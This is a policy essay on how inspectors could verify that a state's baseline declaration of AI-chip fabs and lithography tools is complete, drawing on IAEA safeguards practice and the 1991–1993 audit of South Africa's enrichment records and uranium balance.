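# Verifying that a state's initial declaration of chipmaking tools and fabs is complete

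## What a baseline declaration of chipmaking capacity is and why omissions matter

An initial declaration, or baseline, is the first list a state submits under an arms control or similar agreement, stating what it holds on a fixed date. An agreement to limit the production of AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, would probably begin with one. Each state would list its fabs (the factories that make chips on silicon wafers) and the machines inside them, and inspectors would then visit and count. Confirming that the listed machines exist is easier than confirming that none were left out. If a state lists forty machines and inspectors find all forty, it could still have a forty-first in a warehouse elsewhere.

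No agreement of this kind exists yet, so any account of how inspectors might test such a list has to rely on proposals and on precedents from other fields, especially nuclear inspection.

### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if everything on it exists as described, and complete if nothing that should be on it is missing. The two terms became established together in the early 1990s at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material under safeguards agreements with states. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an undated transcript of agency veterans discussing that period, one of them recalls the phrase pairing them being developed in the offices of Hans Blix, then the director general. The staff debated whether correctness implied completeness and decided it did not, since correctness meant only that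 "if they said they had it, then they did".

According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995), the drafters of the model safeguards agreement had already considered whether a state's declaration should be complete as well as correct, and the agreement covers material a state should have declared as well as material it did declare. But the agency lacked the practical means to check for completeness. Richard Hooper, a former director in its safeguards department, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (2003) that inspectors used to check that a state's first report was correct, then monitor each location on the tacit assumption that the report was complete. The discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq made that assumption hard to defend. In 1991 the agency's Board of Governors told the director general to verify the completeness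 of South Africa's first report, and such checks have been routine since.

Completeness is harder to establish than correctness, and better instruments only partly help. Inspectors can confirm that a declaration is correct by checking each item on it, but those checks can't prove that nothing was left out, so evidence of completeness has to come from outside the list. Hooper's IAEA article describes how the agency's inspectors review facilities' operating histories, compare the declared sites and quantities with whatever else the agency knows, and pursue inconsistencies. This can require access to people and places that the state has no legal duty to provide, which makes the state's cooperation close to indispensable. The drafters of a chip agreement could at least require that access from the start.

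Hooper also mentions about 120 states that had declared little or no nuclear material, and observes that for them correctness and completeness are the same thing. A chip agreement would be similar. Most countries have no advanced fab, so the most common declaration would be "none", and verifying it would only mean checking whether it leaves something out.

The nuclear record suggests that verification tends to fail at undeclared facilities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed how well inspection systems had caught violators. The strongest systems had no known major failures. The earlier nonproliferation system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. However, all of the weapons programmes involved came to light or ended before they produced a weapon.

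### Why an omission at the start outlasts a later one

Once a baseline is in place, much of the monitoring that follows is bookkeeping. Inspectors take the declared stock *D*, add the arrivals *A* that they have recorded since, subtract the recorded removals *R*, and compare the result with what they count on the floor:

expected count = *D* + *A* − *R*

If the state owns *h* machines that it never listed, they are missing from the expected count because they are not in *D*. They are also missing from the actual count, since they are somewhere the inspectors do not visit. The two counts therefore agree year after year.

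Whether inspectors can detect hidden machines by counting may depend on when the state hid them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state owns 100 lithography machines but declares only 94. Over the next year it openly buys five more and scraps three, so inspectors expect 96 and find 96. If the state had instead declared all 100 and hidden six during the year, inspectors would have expected 102 and found 96. The state ends the year with six hidden machines in both cases, but inspectors would find a discrepancy only in the second.

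A state can hide chipmaking capacity most easily before an agreement takes effect, when there are no seals, cameras or inspectors. It also knows roughly what the definitions will cover, because it is helping to negotiate them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the chips themselves. It argues that if an agreement successfully channels all newly made chips into monitored facilities, inspectors need to search for hidden stock only once, when the agreement begins. This reduces inspectors' workload, but the later controls on new chips have no particular way of catching what the first search misses.

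Omitting chipmaking machines from a declaration matters more than omitting chips, because the machines can make more chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the useful life of an AI chip at only a few years, whereas manufacturing capacity can produce chips for many years. A hidden production line could therefore keep replacing a hidden stock of chips as it ages and loses value.

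Inspectors could still detect an unlisted machine. To operate, it needs spare parts, trained engineers, wafers and electricity, any of which might reveal it. But inspectors would have to look for these signs on their own initiative, because the annual count will never show that a machine was left out. Omissions can also be honest mistakes, as when a company loses track of a tool in storage or reads a definition more narrowly than the inspectors do. The count can't distinguish these mistakes from deliberate concealment.

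### Fabs, scanners and process tools

A fab turns thin discs of silicon, called wafers, into chips. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the work as hundreds of steps, each adding material to the wafer or removing it, on dozens of kinds of machine. A new fab costs $10–20 billion, and equipment accounts for 70–80 percent of that, so a declaration that listed buildings but not machines would leave out most of a fab's value.

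The central machine is the scanner. It shines light through a patterned mask and projects a much smaller image of the pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines, called process tools, then etch the exposed pattern into the surface, deposit new films, implant ions that change how the silicon conducts, and inspect the result. The wafer then returns to a scanner for the next layer, and the cycle repeats dozens of times.

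Scanners differ mainly in the light they use. The older kind uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Its most capable version, the immersion scanner, holds a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a much shorter wavelength and can print finer features in a single exposure. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV scanners. ASML and Nikon of Japan make immersion scanners, and Canon sells simpler models. More firms make process tools, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. China is trying to build its own versions of all these tools, but according to IAPS it still relies on stockpiled imports for lithography.

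Discussions of chip production tend to measure capacity in scanners, for practical reasons. Every patterned layer has to pass through a scanner, so the number of scanners limits output. Very few companies make scanners, which are also the most expensive machines in a fab. IAPS gives prices ranging from $5–10 million for a single piece of chipmaking equipment to nearly $400 million for an EUV scanner.

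Counting only EUV scanners would be a mistake, though, because Chinese firms make some AI chips without them, using older machines and less efficient processes, at lower quality and in smaller numbers. IAPS also reports that Huawei has used sprawling networks of affiliated companies to get access to ASML's immersion scanners. A machine bought through an affiliate may well be somewhere other than where one would expect from the sales ledger alone, which makes a baseline harder to compile even in good faith.

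The main precedent concerns uranium, but a tool inventory ought to be far easier to check than a uranium inventory in two respects. First, tools can be counted exactly. Uranium is a bulk material that inspectors weigh and test for enrichment. Every measurement carries some error, and a processing plant always leaves a little uranium in its pipes and waste, so even an honest operator's accounts rarely balance exactly. A scanner, by contrast, is a single large object with a serial number. Second, the scanner's manufacturer normally installs it and often services it for years, which creates a second set of records outside the owner's control.

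Other differences make concealment easier. An owner can dismantle a scanner, ship it, and sell it to a buyer who resells it. A crated scanner emits no radiation and sheds no telltale particles that an inspector could collect with a swab. Owning one is not suspicious in itself, because the same production processes make smartphone chips.

### What the published proposals ask for

Current rules on chipmaking tools govern exports. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan license sales of advanced equipment, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than forty states that coordinate their export controls, also covers such equipment. Under these rules, the seller's government asks where a machine is going, but no state has to list the machines it already has. Several groups have proposed going further, but they have focused mostly on chips and data centres and treated factories as secondary.

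Article V of MIRI's draft treaty gives each state 120 days to submit a register of every cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and quantity of its chips and, where available, their serial numbers, and the state must update it at least every 90 days. Article VI, which covers chip production, requires no equivalent register. Instead, a new technical body coordinates the monitoring of facilities "determined to be producing or potentially producing AI chips", from the fabrication of memory and logic chips through to packaging and assembly. Where monitoring is not feasible, production must stop. States need authorisation to transfer equipment for making AI chips, and even a transfer between two member states requires the consensus of an executive council whose initial members are the United States and China.

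These strict controls would create a record of every AI chipmaking machine that changed hands after the treaty took effect. But Scher and colleagues include no initial count of machines for those records to update, and they do not say how the technical body would determine which facilities are "potentially producing". The gap looks fixable. The draft already defines AI chip manufacturing equipment broadly, to include lithography, deposition, etching, measurement, testing and advanced packaging, and it leaves the full list to an annex, which could also require states to register existing tools. Its provisions for challenge inspections and whistleblower protection could help expose omissions. In their commentary on the chip register, Scher and colleagues remark that declaring the assets of concern is often the first step in a restrictive treaty, and cite the lists of warships that states exchanged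 under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, but they do not extend this point to fabs.

An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), comes closer by proposing a supply chain registry in which key companies register their production facilities with a central verifier. The registry would draw on a thorough assessment of current bottlenecks and crucial actors, so the verifier would presumably have its own view of which companies belong on it and could notice if one failed to register. This would be a modest test of completeness at the level of whole companies. The report also proposes physical inspections of fabs, with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, to confirm, among other things, that each fab has its declared manufacturing capacity.

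An inventory audit mostly tests whether a declaration is correct. It can find an unlisted machine on the premises, but it cannot find a fab that nobody registered. To prevent covert production, Scher and Thiergart rely chiefly on the narrow supply chain. They think tracking critical items such as EUV scanners would probably make it possible to prevent secret chip production for years. This seems reasonable for machines that ASML has yet to deliver, but tracking those already delivered has to start from a list of their current locations. Covering production that uses immersion scanners instead would require a separate list of those machines.

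Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) state the completeness requirement most clearly in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper written mainly by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute. They write that verifiers must check that declarations are "correct and complete", and they define completeness as the absence of omissions. They are concerned with undeclared clusters of AI chips and undeclared uses of declared clusters. They bring up fabs when discussing chips that block prohibited work, noting that this safeguard gives assurance only after an earlier, "less technical setup phase" in which someone locates the fabs, probably with satellite images and human sources. They say little more about that phase.

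Baker and colleagues argue that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part, because a violator who thinks clearly will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. By that reasoning, an omission from the baseline declaration could determine whether the regime works. For example, one of their safeguards against secret data centres is to follow samples of AI chips from manufacture to destruction, but chips from an undeclared fab would never enter the sample.

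Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals, including these three, and their results give a rough measure of the neglect. They found inspections of chip fabs in three proposals and export controls on fab equipment in two, but no proposal had both. Checking completeness requires both, because the tools inspectors find in fabs need to be compared with export-control records of what crossed borders. Their measures for finding hidden capacity cover hidden chips and the buildings that house them.

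Koopmanschap and Barten also give the best reason to think that the neglect does little harm. They judge that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because the plants are too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to hold for the coming years. If they are right, an initial declaration is unlikely to omit an entire leading-edge factory. It could still omit scanners in storage, extra tools at a declared site, or an older fab that its owner describes as making something else. How much these smaller omissions matter depends on how much computing power a violation requires, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that covert fabs become more feasible as that amount falls. They add that tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips would then strengthen the controls. Any such tracking would have to start from a count of the machines that already exist.

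## How inspectors rebuilt South Africa's enrichment history, 1991 to 1993

South Africa is the closest precedent for checking an initial declaration long after the events it covers. From the late 1970s, the country made uranium for weapons in an enrichment plant that international inspectors had never examined. It closed the plant in 1990 and declared its uranium to the IAEA in 1991. The agency then had to work out, mostly from old records, whether the declared stock was everything the plant had made. South Africa had also built six nuclear weapons. It removed their uranium shortly before the inspectors arrived and did not admit the weapons had existed until March 1993.

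### The plants and the 1991 declaration

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with less than 1 percent of the lighter uranium-235 that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant splits its feed into a product richer in uranium-235 and a leftover, called tails, that is poorer in it. Low enriched uranium (LEU) contains less than 20 percent uranium-235, and power reactors typically need 3 to 5 percent. Uranium with 20 percent or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU). South Africa's first bomb used HEU of about 80 percent.

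The state's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) ran two enrichment plants at Pelindaba, near Pretoria. The pilot plant started up in stages from the end of 1974 and produced HEU from January 1978 to November 1989. A larger semi-commercial plant made LEU for the Koeberg power station and reached full operation only in August 1988. The pilot plant used a process developed in South Africa that drove uranium gas and large amounts of hydrogen through small stationary tubes. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who took part in the agency's 1993 visits, describes the process in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) as so inefficient that nobody else considered using it.

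South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and concluded its safeguards agreement with the IAEA on 16 September. Four days later the agency's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, asked the director general to verify that South Africa's inventory of nuclear installations and material was complete. South Africa submitted its initial report on 30 October, stating what it had held on 30 September. In November inspections began, and the director general appointed a team of senior staff to assess whether the inventory was complete.

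According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the agency had sent 22 inspection missions and carried out more than 150 inspections at individual sites by September 1993. These covered routine work under a new safeguards agreement, such as measuring the declared uranium, as well as the audit of old records. The completeness team met South African officials five times before its first report in September 1992, and its members made four more visits before the disclosure and the second report were complete.

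The agency had previously inspected only Koeberg, the SAFARI research reactor and a complex of shielded laboratories. The other plants were of South African design, and von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos recall in *Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud*, an article in the agency's bulletin, that it took a great deal of work to understand how the plants ran. At a joint seminar, the agency explained its accounting methods and the operators explained their plants.

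The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* points out that the initial report listed the HEU but did not mention the weapons programme it had come from. Stumpf (1995), who headed the AEC and had chaired the committee overseeing the dismantling, argues that South Africa had no duty to mention it. He reasons that the treaty applies only from the day a state joins, and that the General Conference had asked about materials and facilities, which did not include finished projects. Agency officials agreed at least in part, with von Baeckmann and colleagues writing that South Africa did not have to state the previous purpose of its uranium.

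### What the team asked for

South Africa first offered the operating records of the closed pilot plant. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the team welcomed the offer but did not consider it sufficient. South Africa then agreed to add:

- the pilot plant's material accounts and its electricity consumption;
- the accounts and operating records of the semi-commercial plant;
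- the historical flows of nuclear material, including everything imported;
- the AEC's own yearly figures for uranium it could not account for, which it had calculated for financial control.

The additions gave the team other records to compare with the operating logs. A plant's logs could agree with each other and still omit a month of production. It is harder to omit that month from the feed register, the product register, the next plant's receipts and the electricity figures as well without creating a discrepancy.

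South Africa's enrichment process used so much electricity that consumption figures were a useful check on its records. But South Africa could supply figures only for 1980 onwards, so they did not cover the pilot plant's first HEU production run, from January 1978 to August 1979, which supplied the first bomb. The figures also came from South Africa, as did the records they were meant to check.

The records survived largely by luck, since safeguards agreements of this type require a state to keep them for only five years. Many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. If the AEC had kept only what was required, inspectors arriving in November 1991 would have had nothing from before late 1986, leaving almost nine of the twelve years of HEU production undocumented. Demetrius Perricos, who headed the team, says in the PNNL transcript that inspectors could assess completeness only because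 the records survived.

### How the team used the records

The team had too many records to study them all closely, so it made random checks of their overall consistency and reviewed in detail only the periods when the plants' output had fluctuated.

Random checks make records harder to forge because the forger can't know which pages the inspectors will pick. The inspectors also reviewed periods when output fluctuated. If a plant's recorded output dropped for several months, they needed to find out whether it had really made less or someone had left part of its output out of the books.

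The pilot plant had several such periods. The longest began in August 1979 and lasted almost two years. Stumpf attributes it to a runaway chemical reaction between the uranium gas and the hydrogen, whereas Kelley says contaminants in locally made uranium gas blocked the plant's millions of tiny holes. The plant restarted in April 1980, but according to Stumpf it delivered no more HEU until July 1981. Some delay was normal, since a plant of this kind must run for months to build up its full range of enrichment. It had also taken about ten months after the whole plant began operating to produce the first HEU in 1978.

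From June to December 1986, the plant made LEU for trial Koeberg fuel instead of HEU. At other times the operators were fitting improved separating elements, and for a short period they fed the plant with depleted uranium. These are all ordinary reasons for low HEU output, but a state might also invent them to hide missing HEU, so the team had to check them against the daily records.

The team compared the declared output with the electricity data, the feed and product registers, and the records of which parts of the plant had been available. It also traced what happened to the HEU after production. The AEC had blended some of it with less enriched uranium for Koeberg and turned some into metal, including fuel for SAFARI. The team drew up a material balance for the plants that did this work and took many measurements of the uranium.

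In September 1992 the IAEA reported that the pilot plant's records agreed with one another and with the declared production over fifteen years. But the uranium-235 balances of both enrichment plants showed apparent discrepancies, and the team spent much of the following year trying to explain them.

None of this exposed the weapons programme, because the AEC had supplied HEU for the bombs and later received it back. The quantity produced could then match the quantity declared without anyone disclosing that the material had been used in weapons.

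### What the pilot plant could have made

If the records agree with one another, the declared HEU probably matches what the operators wrote down, but the operators may not have written everything down. The team therefore asked how much HEU the pilot plant could have produced, given how it was built and how it had run. In simplified form:

possible output = sum over all days of (share of the plant working × daily output at full strength) − losses

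Suppose a plant running at full capacity makes 10 kilograms of HEU a month and loses none, so it could make 120 kilograms in a year (these numbers are invented). If its logs show a four-month shutdown, the possible output falls to 80 kilograms, and a declaration of 80 looks complete. But if the plant secretly ran at full capacity for two of those months, it made another 20 kilograms, and a calculation based on the false logs would miss them.

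This may be why the team gave so much attention to shutdowns. The IAEA reported in 1993 that it had examined many thousands of records of the pilot plant's operation and shutdowns. Von Baeckmann and colleagues describe daily entries showing which separating modules were available, how much uranium went in and at what enrichment, and how much came out as product and tails. One inspector in the PNNL transcript recalls reconstructing fifteen years of operations with hand calculators. The AEC also handed over technical reports, written during the plant's lifetime, on chemical losses peculiar to its gas mixture and building materials.

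The team found it "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of HEU the plant could have made was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared. This is stronger evidence than matching ledgers, because it leaves less room for unrecorded production. But the calculation still depended on South Africa's records of stoppages and losses, and exaggerating either would have made the possible output look too small. The team had forensic laboratories date some sample documents, but it could not settle the matter by running the plant, because South Africa had already removed the separating units from the high-enrichment stages.

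Outsiders cannot judge how closely the amount of HEU declared matched the amount the plant could have made, because neither of the agency's reports gives those amounts or the margin of error between them.

### What South Africa withheld or never recorded

South Africa had imported natural, depleted and low enriched uranium outside international safeguards. The AEC told the team how much, but did not hand over the shipping documents because it wanted to protect its suppliers' identities. Kelley attributes the same restriction in 1993 to the sanctions against South Africa, since naming a supplier could have led to prosecutions of people and companies.

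This mattered to the audit because South Africa could have enriched undeclared uranium imports to HEU without creating a discrepancy in the material balance. Imported LEU was a particular concern because it is already partly enriched. A plant fed with it can produce more HEU than the same plant fed with natural uranium, so a capacity calculation that assumed natural uranium would be too low. South Africa had imported LEU in 1981, for Koeberg fuel according to the AEC. The team analysed samples and found no evidence that any of it had gone into the enrichment plants. Sampling was a sensible way to work around the missing documents, but it could not show that South Africa had declared all its imports.

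Other records had never existed. Weapons designers used natural and depleted uranium as a stand-in for HEU in experimental devices, and neither the AEC nor the weapons builders recorded how much they transferred. They told the team that they had considered it ordinary metal with little nuclear significance or financial value. The team could measure the uranium returned at the end of the programme but had no figure for how much had originally been transferred. The IAEA reported no indication that substantial amounts were missing, but without that figure it could not have concluded much more.

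Kelley gives an example of what such gaps can contain. At Somchem, an armaments plant near Cape Town, inspectors discovered that staff had been investigating depleted uranium for armour-piercing weapons. The AEC had been casting and machining uranium alloys for the work without the knowledge of higher authorities. The officials guiding the inspectors were surprised and embarrassed. A government can declare only what its agencies have told it about, and South Africa's apparently did not know about this work.

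### The 1992 site visits

The team tested the list of facilities in 1992 by touring the declared sites and asking to see some that South Africa had not listed. Two of the unlisted sites turned out to be part of the weapons programme. Von Baeckmann and colleagues say the agency was drawing on information from its member states.

One was Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari desert. The team found a corrugated metal building about twenty metres wide, which its hosts said the air force used for storage and as a workshop. A large concrete ramp, apparently cast on the spot, stood on one side of the floor. The team took environmental samples in and around the building. It reported no evidence of nuclear explosive tests at the location.

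The building stood over a shaft for an underground nuclear test. South Africa had dug two shafts at Vastrap by 1977, and abandoned the site that year after foreign powers noticed the preparations. Stumpf writes that the government sent people back in 1987 to inspect the shafts, and that they built the iron shed over one of them. Kelley writes that the shafts were 391 and 215 metres deep, and that the hosts presented the building as a garage and used a stand for draining engine oil to hide the top of the shaft. Kelley dates the inspectors' first visit to 1993, but the agency had already reported on Vastrap in September 1992, so the details of the cover story may come from a later visit.

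The team's finding was true as worded. South Africa never exploded a device at Vastrap, so there was no debris to detect. But the samples could reveal only a past explosion, and an unused shaft leaves no chemical trace, so to find the shaft someone would have had to ask what was under the floor.

The other site was Building 5000, on the edge of Pelindaba. The AEC described it as a former critical facility, a place where physicists bring nuclear material just to the point of a sustained chain reaction. It said a reactor group had used the building and abandoned it in the early 1980s. The team found it empty apart from some radioactive waste and old equipment. The AEC's account was accurate but left out the building's purpose. According to Kelley, engineers had assembled about 35 kilograms of HEU there around 1979 to check the computer codes they used in designing the bomb. Civilian laboratories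 do similar experiments, and an inspector looking at a building that had stood empty for ten years could hardly have told which kind had been done there.

Von Baeckmann and colleagues recall that South African officials readily opened these places while claiming not to know exactly what had happened there. Some officials may not have known, but Stumpf knew about the weapons because he had chaired the committee that oversaw their dismantling.

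In a carefully worded report in September 1992, the agency stated that the team had found "no evidence" that the list of facilities was incomplete, and that the agency had no other information suggesting undeclared facilities. Yet by then inspectors had visited two buildings that belonged to an undisclosed weapons programme and had been unable to report what either had been for. They had not visited the factory that made most of the weapons.

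The uranium revealed more than the buildings did. Perricos recalls that South Africa had far more HEU than it could have needed to fuel SAFARI, and says that if South Africa had not come clean, "we would have to say it". Von Baeckmann and colleagues write that the agency could have inferred from the size of the stock that much of it came from an abandoned weapons programme. The agency did not publish that inference in 1992, when its priority was to make sure that South Africa had declared all the material.

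Other governments had suspicions too. A month before the disclosure, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium* quoted a January 1993 report in which the outgoing American administration said it had "serious questions" about South Africa's compliance with its treaty obligations. The State Department added that South Africa was cooperating with the agency to clear up the discrepancies.

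### The disclosure and the Circle

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built a limited nuclear deterrent and dismantled it. Two members of the completeness team were at Pelindaba that day to follow up the discrepancies, and they visited some of the programme's main facilities the next day. The agency then added weapons experts to the team and sent it back in April, June and August.

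The most important of these facilities was the Circle, which the agency placed about 15 kilometres from Pelindaba. Armscor, the state arms company, opened it in 1981 and built five of the six completed weapons there. Kelley describes how Armscor hid it. The two main buildings stood in a hollow in the middle of a large vehicle-testing ground, where ordinary traffic and noise helped conceal the work. They looked like storage buildings, so most staff came by bus, and those who drove parked under cover. The managers turned down a request for a volleyball court and tried to keep people indoors when they expected a satellite overhead.

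The initial report had not listed the Circle, and the agreement may not have required it to. The report was an inventory of nuclear material and the places that held it. Armscor returned the last of its HEU to the AEC on 6 September 1991, ten days before the agreement took effect. By then it had also decontaminated the buildings and sent the AEC the equipment for melting and casting HEU. The Circle was therefore a set of workshops with no HEU when the agreement began. Neither of the agency's reports calls the omission a breach.

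A declaration can therefore follow the rules and still leave out the most important building in the programme. If a chip agreement covered only what is on site on a fixed date, a state could empty a fab the week before and omit it. Requiring states to list former sites as well would close this gap, but inspectors would still need a way to find any that a state left out.

After the disclosure, the team could trace the HEU through the years that the earlier accounts had skipped. It audited the transfers between the AEC and Armscor and concluded that all the HEU supplied for weapons had come back before the agreement took effect. The team also had logbooks recording how Armscor had built each completed weapon. It compared these with handwritten lists from the dismantling and matched the identification numbers on the surviving parts to the records. Perricos remembers spending about four days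 in a vault full of papers with a colleague who knew enough Dutch to follow the Afrikaans. Matching individual numbered objects to documents was the part of the inspectors' work in South Africa closest to checking an inventory of chipmaking tools.

The dismantling records also had gaps. South Africa told the team that it had kept no records of dismantling its first device, which it had built for demonstration, or its experimental devices. On 17 March, a week before his speech, de Klerk had ordered the destruction of the programme's documents, and the work was finished on 23 March. There was good reason to destroy bomb designs, and the team itself recommended destroying more of them, but the destruction also removed papers that might have helped to show how far the programme had gone.

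The agency concluded in its September 1993 report that its findings were consistent with the declared scope of the programme. Work on the discrepancy at the semi-commercial plant continued.

### "Anytime, anyplace"

Perricos gives most of the credit to access. Drawing on experience in several countries, he calls it the most important thing an inspector can have. South Africa promised in a letter that inspectors could go "anytime, anyplace", though Stumpf's version of the promise adds "within reason". The team went wherever it had a hint of something.

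The promise was a matter of policy and went beyond what the agreement required. Kelley stresses that the 1993 weapons visits were not inspections in the legal sense, because the activities had taken place before South Africa joined the treaty. South Africa could set conditions, and it barred the team from investigating foreign suppliers or asking about the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the weapons.

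South Africa also turned down at least one request. At Somchem, managers showed the inspectors a publicity film that included a section on winding fibre into tubes for missile bodies. The same technique can make rotors for gas centrifuges, another kind of enrichment machine. The inspectors asked to see the winding shop, and the managers came back with a foreign ministry official who refused, saying centrifuges were outside the scope of the investigation. Kelley learned years later that Somchem had made carbon-fibre rotors for a promising centrifuge programme.

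The agency knew part of this. In 1992 its team had toured the abandoned centrifuge laboratories at Pelindaba and seen a number of rotors, but it missed a place that could make more of them. The equivalent in a chip agreement would be a workshop that builds scanners, which matters at least as much as a fab that uses them.

This episode seems to conflict with the agency's 1993 report, which mentions no refusal and thanks South Africa for arranging access to every facility the team asked to visit. Both accounts may be accurate, since Somchem is on the list of sites visited and the refusal concerned one workshop inside it.

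The agency kept checking long after 1993. Kelley reports that it revisited the main sites in 2004, and formally concluded only in 2010 that it had no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities in South Africa. By then it had lost most of its working papers from the 1993 weapons visits. Staff searching in 2004 found almost none of the detailed records or photographs. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year.

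## How the gap in South Africa's uranium balance was found and narrowed

In 1992 the IAEA reported that the uranium-235 at South Africa's two enrichment plants did not balance, but it did not say by how much. South Africa has never published its own calculation. The fullest public reconstruction is by Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) works through the pilot plant's balance using figures that South African officials had released piecemeal. According to VERTIC (2021), a British group that studies verification, South Africa is the only practical case of anyone trying to verify how much material an enrichment programme made outside international safeguards.

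### The balance equations

An enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235. Whatever enters as feed must leave as HEU, LEU or tails, apart from what stays inside the plant or escapes as a loss. Ignoring losses for the moment, Cochran writes one equation for all the uranium and another for the uranium-235 alone:

*F* = *H* + *L* + *T*

*f* × *F* = *h* × *H* + *l* × *L* + *t* × *T*

The capital letters are the kilograms of feed, HEU, LEU and tails. The small letters are the fraction of each that is uranium-235. Substituting the first equation into the second removes the feed and gives the amount of uranium-235 in the HEU:

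*h* × *H* = [*h* ÷ (*h* − *f*)] × [(*f* − *t*) × *T* − (*l* − *f*) × *L*]

The term that matters most is (*f* − *t*) × *T*. South Africa disclosed that its feed was 0.711 percent uranium-235 and that its tails averaged 0.456 percent. Each kilogram of tails therefore contained 2.55 grams less uranium-235 than a kilogram of feed, and that difference went into the enriched product. Cochran learned from other sources that South Africa put the pilot plant's tails at 370,643 kilograms. At 2.55 grams per kilogram, about 945 kilograms of uranium-235 had gone into the product.

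Some of that never became HEU for weapons. The plant also made fuel for SAFARI and trial fuel for Koeberg, and Cochran subtracted an estimate for each. He subtracted a larger amount for start-ups, when the plant discharged tails for months while uranium-235 built up inside it and no product came out. Cochran attributed about 37,000 kilograms of tails to the plant's two start-ups, in 1977 and 1980. His figures imply roughly this split:

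| Where the uranium-235 went | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Tails | 1,690 |
| HEU available for weapons | 758 |
| Building up inside the plant at start-up | 94 |
| LEU for Koeberg | 81 |
| HEU for SAFARI | 36 |
| Total in the feed | about 2,660 |

Cochran assumed that all the HEU for weapons was 90 percent uranium-235, so 758 kilograms of uranium-235 would correspond to 843 kilograms of HEU. Inspectors could compare such a figure with the amount South Africa had declared, and a shortfall in the declared amount might mean that someone had kept some HEU back.

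### Why the tails mattered so much

The depleted uranium tails held more than twice as much uranium-235 as the HEU did, and the operators had hardly measured them. The IAEA found that the AEC had accounted for its enriched uranium by methods in line with the safeguards practice of the time. But the AEC had no formal programme to control the quality of its depleted uranium measurements, which it said was because the plant's managers put a low financial value on the material. An inspector who worked on the problem says in PNNL's *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa* that the South Africans "simply attached no value to it at all" and hauled it away.

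Cochran reports that the operators had filled about 600 cylinders with tails in layers, usually five or six to a cylinder. Over the plant's life the tails had ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 percent uranium-235, so one layer could be three times as rich as the next. The tails were stored as uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature, so the layers do not mix by themselves. Sampling the top of a cylinder therefore gives little information about the bottom. Stumpf confirms that nobody had homogenised the contents or analysed them accurately enough for safeguards, but puts the number of cylinders at "more than 270".

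The AEC estimated that its average for the tails, 0.456 percent, had a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. This looks like a small error, but it applies to a very large quantity of uranium:

0.00071 × 370,643 kg ≈ 263 kg of uranium-235

Doubling this gives the range within which the true value should fall about 95 percent of the time, plus or minus 526 kilograms. Cochran's best estimate of 758 kilograms could therefore have been anything from about 230 to 1,280. (The paper's abstract gives the uncertainty as 256 kilograms, apparently with two digits swapped.)

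The percentage error grows because the HEU estimate depends on the difference in uranium-235 content between the feed and the tails, which is only 0.255 percentage points. An error of 0.071 percentage points is about 16 percent of the tails figure but 28 percent of that difference. After Cochran subtracts the uranium-235 that went elsewhere, the error is 35 percent of what remains.

Cochran used the AEC's published figure of 526 kilograms to check whether the tails caused the uncertainty. Assuming that they caused all of it, he calculated the quantity of tails that would produce it and got 367,000 kilograms, within 1 percent of the South African figure. Errors in measuring the HEU, the LEU and the feed must therefore have added very little to the uncertainty.

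The IAEA team received the AEC's yearly figures for unaccounted uranium but left them out of its evaluation because the AEC had lacked suitable instruments to measure the uranium held up in the process equipment. Managers had also been unwilling to interrupt production to drain condensers or move material to where staff could measure it.

### How large the gap was

The only public clue to the size of the discrepancy is a remark by the AEC, which Cochran cites from a talk Stumpf gave in Washington in July 1993. Responding to press reports, the AEC said that the uncertainty of 526 kilograms was over five times the "actual discrepancy", so the discrepancy was less than 105 kilograms of uranium-235. Cochran guessed that it was also more than 88 kilograms, because the AEC would have said six times if the uncertainty had been that large. He also assumed it was a shortage, since a surplus would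 hardly have caused concern.

The upper limit is fairly secure, but the lower one depends on a choice of words, and Cochran concedes in a note that the true figure could be smaller. The timing is also unclear, because the IAEA team had been working on the discrepancy for most of a year by July 1993, and the AEC may have been describing only the part that remained unresolved.

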